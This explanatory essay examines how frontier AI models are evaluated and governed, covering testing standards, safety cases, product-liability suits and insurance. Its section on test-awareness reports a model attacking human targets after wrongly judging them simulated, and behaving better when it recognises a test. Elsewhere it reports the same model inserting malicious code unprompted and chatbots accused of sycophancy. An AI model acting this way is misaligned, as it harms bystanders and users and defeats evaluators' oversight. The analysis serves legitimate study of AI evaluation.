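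Harder tests are expensive to make. To measure the difficulty of a 27-hour task properly, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend more than three working days on it. Cotra, who works at METR, says it has often had to guess how long its longest tasks take people. AI has not yet solved this problem. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

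### When a model says it is being tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less when they detected an emissions test. An AI model may also behave differently during a test, even if nobody designed it to. After the July incident, AISI reran the scenario as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's written reasoning often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its human targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

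UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

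A hypothetical model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.5 per cent of tasks that it identifies as tests. If it identifies 80 per cent of a regulator's tests, the regulator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.4 per cent. With a limit of 2 per cent, the model would pass when it should fail.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning contains the claim that the situation is simulated. This rule is sensible and would be easy to include in a standard. It would prevent developers from dismissing bad results for that reason, but regulators would still need another way to judge how far to trust good results.

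### Effort, and harm outside the test

A low score may only mean that the testers gave up too early. If a model solves a challenge in 3 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In March 2026, AISI researchers published results from a simulated company network in which a complete takeover required 32 steps. When they let the models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent. Processing the extra tokens took more money but no special skill. A pass mark therefore has to specify a budget of attempts or tokens, much as the limit for an infusion pump has to specify a period.

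Whether a score predicts harm is the hardest thing to establish. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam, and point out that practising law is different from passing the exam. Similarly, a real attacker has to choose a victim, avoid the people defending the network, and find a way to profit. A model might be good at capture-the-flag hacking challenges but poor at these other tasks. But a model with a mediocre score could still do a lot of damage if it helped thousands of unskilled criminals.

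Cybersecurity had the same problem with multifactor authentication, which protected individual accounts well but was only weakly linked to fewer insurance claims. Insurers at least had claims to compare, whereas nobody has similar records linking AI models' test scores to the harm the models later caused.

### What the standards committees have written

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to shortcuts, such as letting a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but under the proposal they could start as late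 as December 2027 for most of these systems.

The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. It requires providers to have written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reporting, much as ISO 13485 does for makers of medical devices. Other drafts cover risk management, bias, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. No single accuracy figure could suit both software that marks exams and software that sorts job applications, so the provider has to choose and justify suitable measures and limits.

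None of this fills the gap in Article 55. The Commission asked the committee for standards on high-risk systems, and did not ask it to say how a developer should test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. Even if JTC 21 finishes all its work, the developer of a model like Mythos 5 will still have only the Code of Practice to follow.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a general standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it follows the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work, but it does not show whether a particular model can break into a network.

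NIST published a voluntary framework for AI risks in January 2023. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, no pass mark. NIST has since moved closer to testing. Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models advises developers to identify threats, measure the relevant abilities and prepare safeguards before release. In January 2026 it published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models. Such guidance could help two laboratories get the same score from the same model, but the developer would still decide what to do with the score.

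### What the companies have written

Developers have been faster to set thresholds for danger, but have mostly described them in words. OpenAI's 2025 framework put a model in its "high" category for cyber risk if, for example, it could automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that helped with major attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's policy that year set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although it did for biological weapons. A capture-the-flag score cannot be compared directly with these descriptions, so each company's staff have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

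The companies can also change the pass mark. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. But its requirements can still depend on the least careful competitor, so they aren't really fixed in advance.

AI companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on good practice, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This work can help developers use the same terms and adopt each other's better methods. The Forum does not test models for the public or decide whether a member may release one.

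### The proposed testing body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something much closer to a regulator. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested an American standards body under federal oversight, with most of its money coming from industry. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body sets benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and updates them as models improve.
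2. Developers voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.
5. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually writes secret tests of its own so that developers can't train their models to pass.

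On paper, this proposal does better on the five questions than anything American law now requires of AI developers. An outsider would run the tests, failure would keep a model off the market, and the secret questions would make cheating harder. But Hassabis did not propose pass marks for any of the dangers, so the body would have to start by setting them, the step on which there is no agreement.

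The companies had a practical reason to want a predictable test. The US government had recently frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A company that knows the pass mark in advance can plan for it, a usual advantage of a rule over an open-ended duty.

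By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together. OpenAI confirmed this, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The plan then lost its federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and that the companies hoped to launch the body themselves by early 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have.

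Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the organisers had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Some of them doubted that CAISI had the resources. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology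 says outside testers also need measurement standards and a rule that companies must fix the faults the testers find. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) also urges governments to give the companies' offer legal force.

### Should evaluations count as standards?

Abdu and Jacobs have a more basic objection to this way of governing AI. They use NIST's definition of a technical standard as an agreed way of doing something, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised body. Most industries agree on a standard first, then evaluate whether products meet it. They argue that in AI, evaluations "precede and, rhetorically, replace agreed-upon standards".

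Abdu and Jacobs argue that a company can choose the evaluations that make its model look good, because there are many competing evaluations and little agreement about which suits which purpose. When the company describes the results in the language of standards, its choice gains an authority that no committee has given it. The people who build the models, they argue, then decide what harm is acceptable, instead of the public and experts in fields such as privacy and civil rights. They want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with a formal role for the public interest in writing both.

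The first step fits the cyber example well, since three developers could use the same challenge and reach three different decisions. The evidence for the other steps is thinner and consists mostly of statements by companies and government bodies. These statements show how those organizations talk about evaluations more clearly than they show how much officials rely on them.

It may also be a mistake to insist that standards always come first. The Orange Book set its criteria first, and much of the work that followed went into features few customers wanted. A cyber standard for AI fixed before July 2026 might have counted flags and ignored attacks on bystanders. Evaluators often have to experiment before a committee can know what to standardise. Dario Amodei made a similar point when he told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was immature. Abdu and Jacobs, who quote him, see this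 argument as a way of delaying regulation. It can be, but the evidence from METR and AISI suggests that he was also right.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think turning existing evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem. Doing so might give a poor test more authority than it deserves, as courts did with employers' complaint procedures when they accepted them without asking whether the procedures worked.

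### Would the companies go easy on themselves?

The founders of an industry body might write tests that their own models can pass and that smaller rivals can't afford. For example, they could require a month of testing before each release, which Google could afford more easily than a start-up, and set a lenient limit on cyber ability, which would help every large developer. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea. Both men run competing companies, so they have interests of their own.

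The best argument for involving the developers is that nobody else knows enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outsider may miss. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A committee working only from public documents would have seen very little of that evidence.

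But METR did see the evidence, and it could publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps. AISI's staff, not Anthropic's, found the attacks in July. So outsiders can do much of this work if they have access and enough money, although developers will probably still be better at explaining how their own models and safeguards work.

Developers can help a committee write a better test method, because they know how to get the most out of a model and where its filters are weak, but they have no special expertise in how much risk of a cyberattack the public should accept. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving that decision to public bodies. NIST, the national laboratories, and the security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as American agencies already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The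 proposal's six-month deadline seems optimistic, because biologists can sort germs by how they spread and whom they kill, while AI evaluators still disagree about what their scores mean.

### Safety cases for AI models

If nobody can agree on a score, a developer could present a safety case instead, as the makers of self-driving cars will have to do under the new UN rules. Google DeepMind already plans to review safety cases when its models reach certain danger thresholds, according to *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. In 2024, researchers including staff at AISI published a template for a cyber safety case. It has four main parts:

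1. The top claim is that releasing the model will not create an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer lists the ways in which it could, such as helping a beginner write malicious software or an expert find new flaws.
3. For each one, the developer chooses tasks that resemble part of a real attack.
4. Tests show that the model cannot do these tasks well enough to matter, even when the testers try hard to make it succeed.

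This argument works only while models are weak. It is poorly suited to Mythos 5, which tried to slip malicious code into a real project without being told to. The developer of a strong model has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent misuse, or that the model won't misbehave on its own. Both claims are harder to support. A filter may stop every attack the testers think of but miss one they didn't, and a model may behave well only because it has recognized that it is being tested.

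The table compares safety cases with the other approaches.

| Question | European drafts | Companies' frameworks | Proposed testing body | AI safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Yes in aim, but not for Article 55 | Depends on the tests each company picks | Unknown until it writes its tests | Yes in aim; it depends on the argument |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | The provider sets its own limits | Mostly descriptions in words | None so far | Only if the developer sets one for each claim |
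| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Partly, with the provider's records | Rarely, from what is public | Yes, if it tests models itself | Only with the developer's evidence |
| Does failure have a consequence? | No presumption of conformity | A fine in some states for breaking the framework | None announced | None, unless a law or framework requires approval |
| Does anyone revise it? | Slowly | The companies, when they choose | Every three months, if it follows Hassabis's plan | The developer, ideally for each new model |

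As with cars, a safety case can combine several kinds of evidence and change with each new model, so it may not go out of date as quickly as a fixed threshold. But it can look stronger than it is. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model will also be tempted to assume from the start that the model is safe, as the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was.

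Safety cases still need pass marks, but people can set them for narrower claims, which should make agreement easier. Experts may never agree on how many captured flags make a model too dangerous to release. But if a developer claims that its filters block requests for malicious software, experts could more easily agree that outside testers should get 200 hours to try to defeat the filters. A regulator could reject the claim if the testers found a method that worked repeatedly.

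## Could lawsuits or insurers force better AI evaluations?

Juries can decide that a developer tested too little, and insurers can refuse a policy, without an agreed pass mark, so either could put pressure on AI developers sooner than a standards committee. How much they can achieve depends on the kind of harm. A popular chatbot has so many users that even rare failures produce victims, transcripts and claims. A model that helps someone release a dangerous virus might do so only once, with no earlier case to learn from and more damage than any company could pay for.

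### What the plaintiffs say was missing

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents say ChatGPT isolated Adam from his loved ones and coached him towards his death.

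In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents also make an unusually specific criticism of the company's evaluations. They allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model to about a week so that it could launch ahead of Google, and that the tests used single messages, although people have long conversations with the chatbot. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions in the single-message test, but only 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it over several messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and points out that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

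Other plaintiffs name different gaps. The table summarises their allegations, most of which no court has tested.

| Case | What the plaintiffs say was missing | Could another developer copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | Age checks, and a way to keep sexual content from children | Yes |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) | Tests that use long conversations, and time to run them | Yes, for the conversations; nobody has said how much time is enough |
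| Seven suits against OpenAI (November 2025) | A response to internal warnings about GPT-4o | Only if the warnings become public |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting suits (2026) | A report to the police about an account that OpenAI had flagged | Partly; a developer needs a rule for which flags to report |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* (2026) | Ending a conversation about suicide, or alerting emergency services | Yes |
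| Suits by eight states (October 2026) | Sufficient safety testing, and safeguards that are hard to bypass | No; "sufficient" is another open-ended duty |

The seven November suits concern six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that people inside OpenAI had warned that GPT-4o was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A developer could test for sycophancy by having simulated users state increasingly delusional beliefs over 50 messages and counting how often the model agrees, but the suits do not establish how much agreement is too much.

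### What courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in a lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected, at least at that stage, the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge accepted that Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, as she could over a defective product.

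Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Without public terms, other developers can't tell from the settlements whether Character.AI agreed to run any tests or what its existing tests had shown, whereas an FTC consent order at least lists what the company must do.

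The cases against OpenAI are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court put twelve of them, including *Raine*, under one judge to avoid repeated argument over the same points (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Raines had opposed this, and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused the suits until the judge was in place. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal reported 33 cases in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

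The main legal dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines argue ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If it is a service, as OpenAI maintains, the families will generally have to show that the company was careless.

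Judges may be able to rule on one feature of a chatbot without deciding whether the whole chatbot is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes two cases in which courts asked whether a feature, such as a warning or a default setting, worked like part of an ordinary product. This approach suits safety testing because a court can examine how a developer tested one safeguard. But even if the Raines win, the verdict probably won't set how many long conversations a developer must test. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* likewise blamed the design of Autopilot without saying how to change it.

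### The state suits

State attorneys general could get more specific results. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses suits that eight of them filed on 14 October. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe. In a settlement, a state could require OpenAI to test every new model in long conversations and publish the results.

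The states mostly complain about frequent harms, such as bad medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They also warn of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is unusual because the alleged danger comes partly from the testing itself. A court that considered this claim might have to decide what precautions a developer owes to strangers while evaluating a model, a question that AISI's tests of Mythos 5 also raised.

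Like SB 53, though, suits over deceptive claims give a developer a reason to say less in public about safety.

### Does the law reward testing or silence?

A developer's own evaluations can prove what it knew. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful-death case against OpenAI while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that knowing about self-harm may differ from knowing about harm to others. A test for one danger may therefore be weak evidence of what the developer knew about the other.

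Plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents before trial. Chambers notes that a company may have to hand over its testing and risk assessments even if it eventually wins. This is one of the few ways the public can learn what a developer found, but it also gives the developer a reason to limit what it tests for.

A company that never scanned conversations for threats could more often argue that it could not have known what an attacker planned. OpenAI makes this argument in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). After an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead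 of safety* (2026) reports that later suits allege public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to tell the authorities, which OpenAI disputes.

These invented figures illustrate when a developer could save money by not testing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new chatbot has a serious fault. If the developer launches without knowing about the fault, lawsuits will cost it $100 million. If it knows and launches anyway, they will cost $300 million, because juries punish companies that ignore a known danger. A test that would reliably find the fault costs $1 million.

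- If a repair costs $20 million, testing and repairing cost $3 million on average, while skipping the test costs $10 million. The developer tests.
- If the only repair is a delay that costs $150 million, testing and repairing cost $16 million on average. Skipping the test still costs $10 million, so the developer saves money by not looking.

The law reduces this advantage. A company can be negligent for missing a danger it should have discovered, and many American courts expect a manufacturer to test its products and know what an expert in the field would know. If a court punished the failure to test as heavily as a known fault, skipping the test would cost $30 million in the example, and the developer would test in both cases. Strict liability would also help the families in San Francisco, because they would have less need to prove what OpenAI knew. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a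 product therefore affects how much a developer gains from not testing.

American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Test results rarely get the same protection. A developer may try to keep them secret by having lawyers direct the testing, as companies do with investigations after a data breach. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

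Laws that require testing prevent developers from choosing not to look for problems. California's SB 53 does this in part, but only for catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover the harms in the chatbot cases, which are the ones private lawsuits are most likely to produce evidence about.

Lawsuits are much less useful against rare catastrophes. Families have transcripts of what ChatGPT told their children, but investigators may never learn which model, if any, helped someone make a weapon. The first lawsuit would also come after the disaster, and the developer might not be able to pay for the damage.

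### Certification in exchange for protection

A developer would have less reason to fear its own test results if passing an outside check protected it from lawsuits. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, set out such a plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

1. A public commission licenses private bodies to write safety standards and check developers against them.
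2. A developer that wants a certificate picks one of these bodies and submits to its checks. Nobody has to take part.
3. A certified developer gains protection from injury suits over its customers' misuse of its models.
4. The commission audits the private bodies. If one does careless work, it can lose its licence, and the developers it certified then lose their protection.

The plan offers developers something they want without requiring legislators to write technical rules. Each private body could also revise its standard as models change. The threat in the last step is meant to stop the bodies from being too lenient, because a developer that picks a careless body risks losing its protection if that body fails.

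The threat of losing its authority may be a weaker check on a certifying body than it looks. European governments have the same power over the notified bodies that certify medical devices, but inspectors still missed the fraud at the breast implant maker PIP. A commission might also hesitate to close a body that had certified most of the industry, because that would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once.

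If certification protected developers from lawsuits, victims would lose the most if the standard were poor. They would be much like patients after *Riegel*, who generally cannot sue over the design of a fully approved device. But the FDA examines those devices first, while a certificate for an AI model would rest on evaluations with no agreed pass marks. The protection would also stop many suits before plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so the public would learn less about what developers had found.

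A narrower exchange would be easier to defend. The protection could cover only the hazards the outside body had tested, so a good result on cyberattacks would not block a suit about a teenager's death. It could also follow Ohio's data-security law and give the developer a defence that it has to prove in court, so plaintiffs could still obtain the test results and challenge them. Protection from suits over catastrophes is worth less to a developer, which could not pay the damages anyway, and does nothing to compensate the victims.

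### Why insurers are backing away

Insurers could also reward testing by charging less to cover models that do well. So far, many have instead asked to exclude AI losses from business policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests. More than 60 insurers that cover property and accidents filed for such exclusions in 2026.

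Insurers don't have to use approved AI exclusions, and they have not yet used all of them. Most existing policies don't mention AI and therefore generally cover it, much as ordinary business policies once covered hacking. But CSIS expects exclusions to become common as policies are renewed. A company that loses its cover may use AI less or use it without insurance, and it can do either without a better test.

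A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool itself, while underwriters at Beazley ask set questions about how a client manages AI. These policies usually pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. That may be enough for a shop whose chatbot promises the wrong refunds, but the largest developers face much bigger claims. CSIS reports that OpenAI can obtain only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer that covers a small part of a developer's possible losses has little reason to pay for an expensive evaluation of the developer's models.

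CSIS explains the retreat with a list of nine conditions that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI fails three of them:

- The largest possible loss is too big or too uncertain.
- Insurers cannot estimate how often losses will happen.
- The client knows much more about the risk than the insurer does.

The think tank counts five more conditions under strain in its summary, which cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, but six in its list of main findings. The difference doesn't affect the three clear failures, and evaluations could help with the second and third of these.

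CSIS overstates insurers' influence when it calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and credits insurers with having shaped corporate cybersecurity. It concedes that the cyber insurance market matured without a reliable way to verify what clients told insurers. For AI, it proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify such information, and that NIST collect incident reports so that insurers can study the losses.

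### Setting a price with test scores

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI changes too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using evaluation scores instead. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI products, and several co-authors work for insurers, brokers or AI developers. Most of them therefore have a commercial interest in a larger market, but they also know what underwriters need.

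Suppose a shop's AI agent handles a million conversations a year. A tester runs 10,000 trial conversations, and the agent promises an undeserved refund in 20 of them. If each mistake costs $50, the insurer can expect about 2,000 mistakes and $100,000 of losses a year. The developer then improves the agent, and it makes only five mistakes in the next 10,000 trials. Expected losses fall to $25,000, so the insurer can cut the premium by up to $75,000 without losing money on the change. This gives the shop a financial reason to ask for a better-tested agent.

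The same method fails for catastrophes. If 10,000 trials produce no disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 disasters in a million uses. Nobody expects that many, but the trials alone cannot rule it out. An insurer would have to rely on expert judgement about how a disaster might happen, and would have no insurance claims to check that judgement against.

Losses may also come all at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of business uses depend on three companies' models, so one faulty update could cause claims from thousands of clients on the same day. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those companies for now. The exclusion is prudent for insurers, but it leaves out the developers whose evaluations matter most.

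### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC published AIUC-1 in 2025, a standard for AI agents that companies sell to other businesses, such as programs that answer customers' questions and change their bookings. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society.

One requirement is that, at least every three months, the company must have outside specialists test whether they can make its agent produce offensive content, dangerous advice or deceptive answers. For a pharmacy's agent, a tester might pose as an angry customer who insists on mixing two medicines, then try the same request in several languages and over a longer conversation. An accredited auditor checks whether the company has met the standard. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, an American firm that also audits information security. A certificate can help the company obtain insurance,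 as ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced in early 2026.

This is better than a cyber questionnaire because somebody outside the company tries to make the product fail, and testing every three months suits software that changes often. But the requirement doesn't set how many failures are too many. AIUC benefits when more companies seek the certificate, so it has a reason to keep the standard achievable, though if it pays claims on the agents it insures, it also has a reason to keep the standard strict. Fire insurers were in a similar position when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests lasted.

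AIUC-1 mainly concerns businesses that build on other companies' models. A good result for an AI booking agent is very weak evidence of whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

### A compulsory insurer for catastrophes

Trout argues that insurance helps most with catastrophes, because customers already push companies to prevent small accidents and product defects, so insurers add less there. This position is surprising because Trout works at AIUC, whose standard deals mainly with those smaller harms, though the company could also gain from a law that made AI insurance compulsory. Trout notes that AIUC did not fund the research.

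Trout describes several reasons why frontier AI developers might take too little care. They are racing for customers, and their founders may be overconfident. When one developer pays for safety research, its rivals benefit without paying. A disaster at one company could also damage public trust in all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in nuclear power, but a company deciding how much to test would not bear all of that harm itself.

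The remedy is a narrow law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. They would preferably do this through a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because nobody outside the company would then have money at stake.

Sharing losses through a mutual insurer might improve evaluations. Suppose five developers split losses equally and one of them causes $20 billion of damage, so each pays $4 billion. The other four would have good reason to inspect that developer's models beforehand, and they employ people who know how to do it. The mutual could refuse to cover a model until it passed a test. Unlike buyers of cyber insurance, its members could not switch to a more lenient insurer.

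But the developer that caused the accident also pays $4 billion instead of $20 billion, assuming it could have paid the full amount. This moral hazard will outweigh the benefit unless the mutual inspects its members well and charges the riskier ones more.

Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers could help. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer to cover them, and a plant's inspection rating came to affect its premium. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decades, but the decline can't be credited entirely to insurance, because federal regulators had also tightened their rules and could close a plant. The utilities also ran similar, slowly changing machines and mostly did not compete for customers, whereas AI developers are rivals and might refuse to show one another how their best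 models work.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance to do much less. They think AI insurers will probably repeat what cyber insurers did and focus on limiting legal liability instead of the risk itself. Exclusions and payment caps save an insurer money without making any model safer. AI is also as hard to insure as hacking, for much the same reasons. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability and insurance cannot substitute for direct regulation.

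Their argument is strongest against ordinary, voluntary AI cover, and insurers' recent exclusions are consistent with it. It is less decisive against a compulsory mutual insurer, because the law could forbid exclusions and prevent members from leaving. Trout doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer without a mandate, so the two sides disagree less about the current market than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about whether legislators could design an insurer that behaved better.

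The mutual would still need a test that predicts catastrophic harm. No one else has managed to develop one, and an inspector with $4 billion at stake has no better test than AISI or METR. The five members might also agree on a lenient test, particularly if they all wanted to launch new models that year. A government seat on the board, or outside inspectors whom the members could not dismiss, would make this less likely.

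The table applies the five questions to the main proposals.

| Question | Injury suits | Certification for protection | AIUC-1 | Compulsory mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Yes, to an injury that has happened | Depends on the private body's standard | Yes, for common failures of AI agents | Yes in aim; nobody has a proven test |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | No; a jury decides afterwards | Yes, if the body sets one | For how often to test, not for the number of failures | The mutual would set it |
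| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Partly, if internal records become public | Only with access to the model | Yes, with access to the agent | Members could, if they shared their models |
| Does failure have a consequence? | Damages, often years later | Loss of protection from suits | No certificate, and perhaps no insurance | A higher premium, or no cover |
| Does anyone revise it? | Only through new cases | The private bodies, if the commission insists | AIUC | The mutual, after tests and incidents |

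Even a well-run mutual pays only when one of its members is legally liable. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to shut down a city's hospitals. If the victims have to prove that the developer's security was careless, and the evidence is ambiguous, the mutual may owe nothing and will have less reason to demand better security. Trout therefore thinks the mandate would work best with a no-fault rule, under which the developer pays for a catastrophe its model causes even if nobody can show that the developer was careless. Legislators would then have to define in advance which catastrophes count as caused by a model, which is difficult when a human criminal also played a part.
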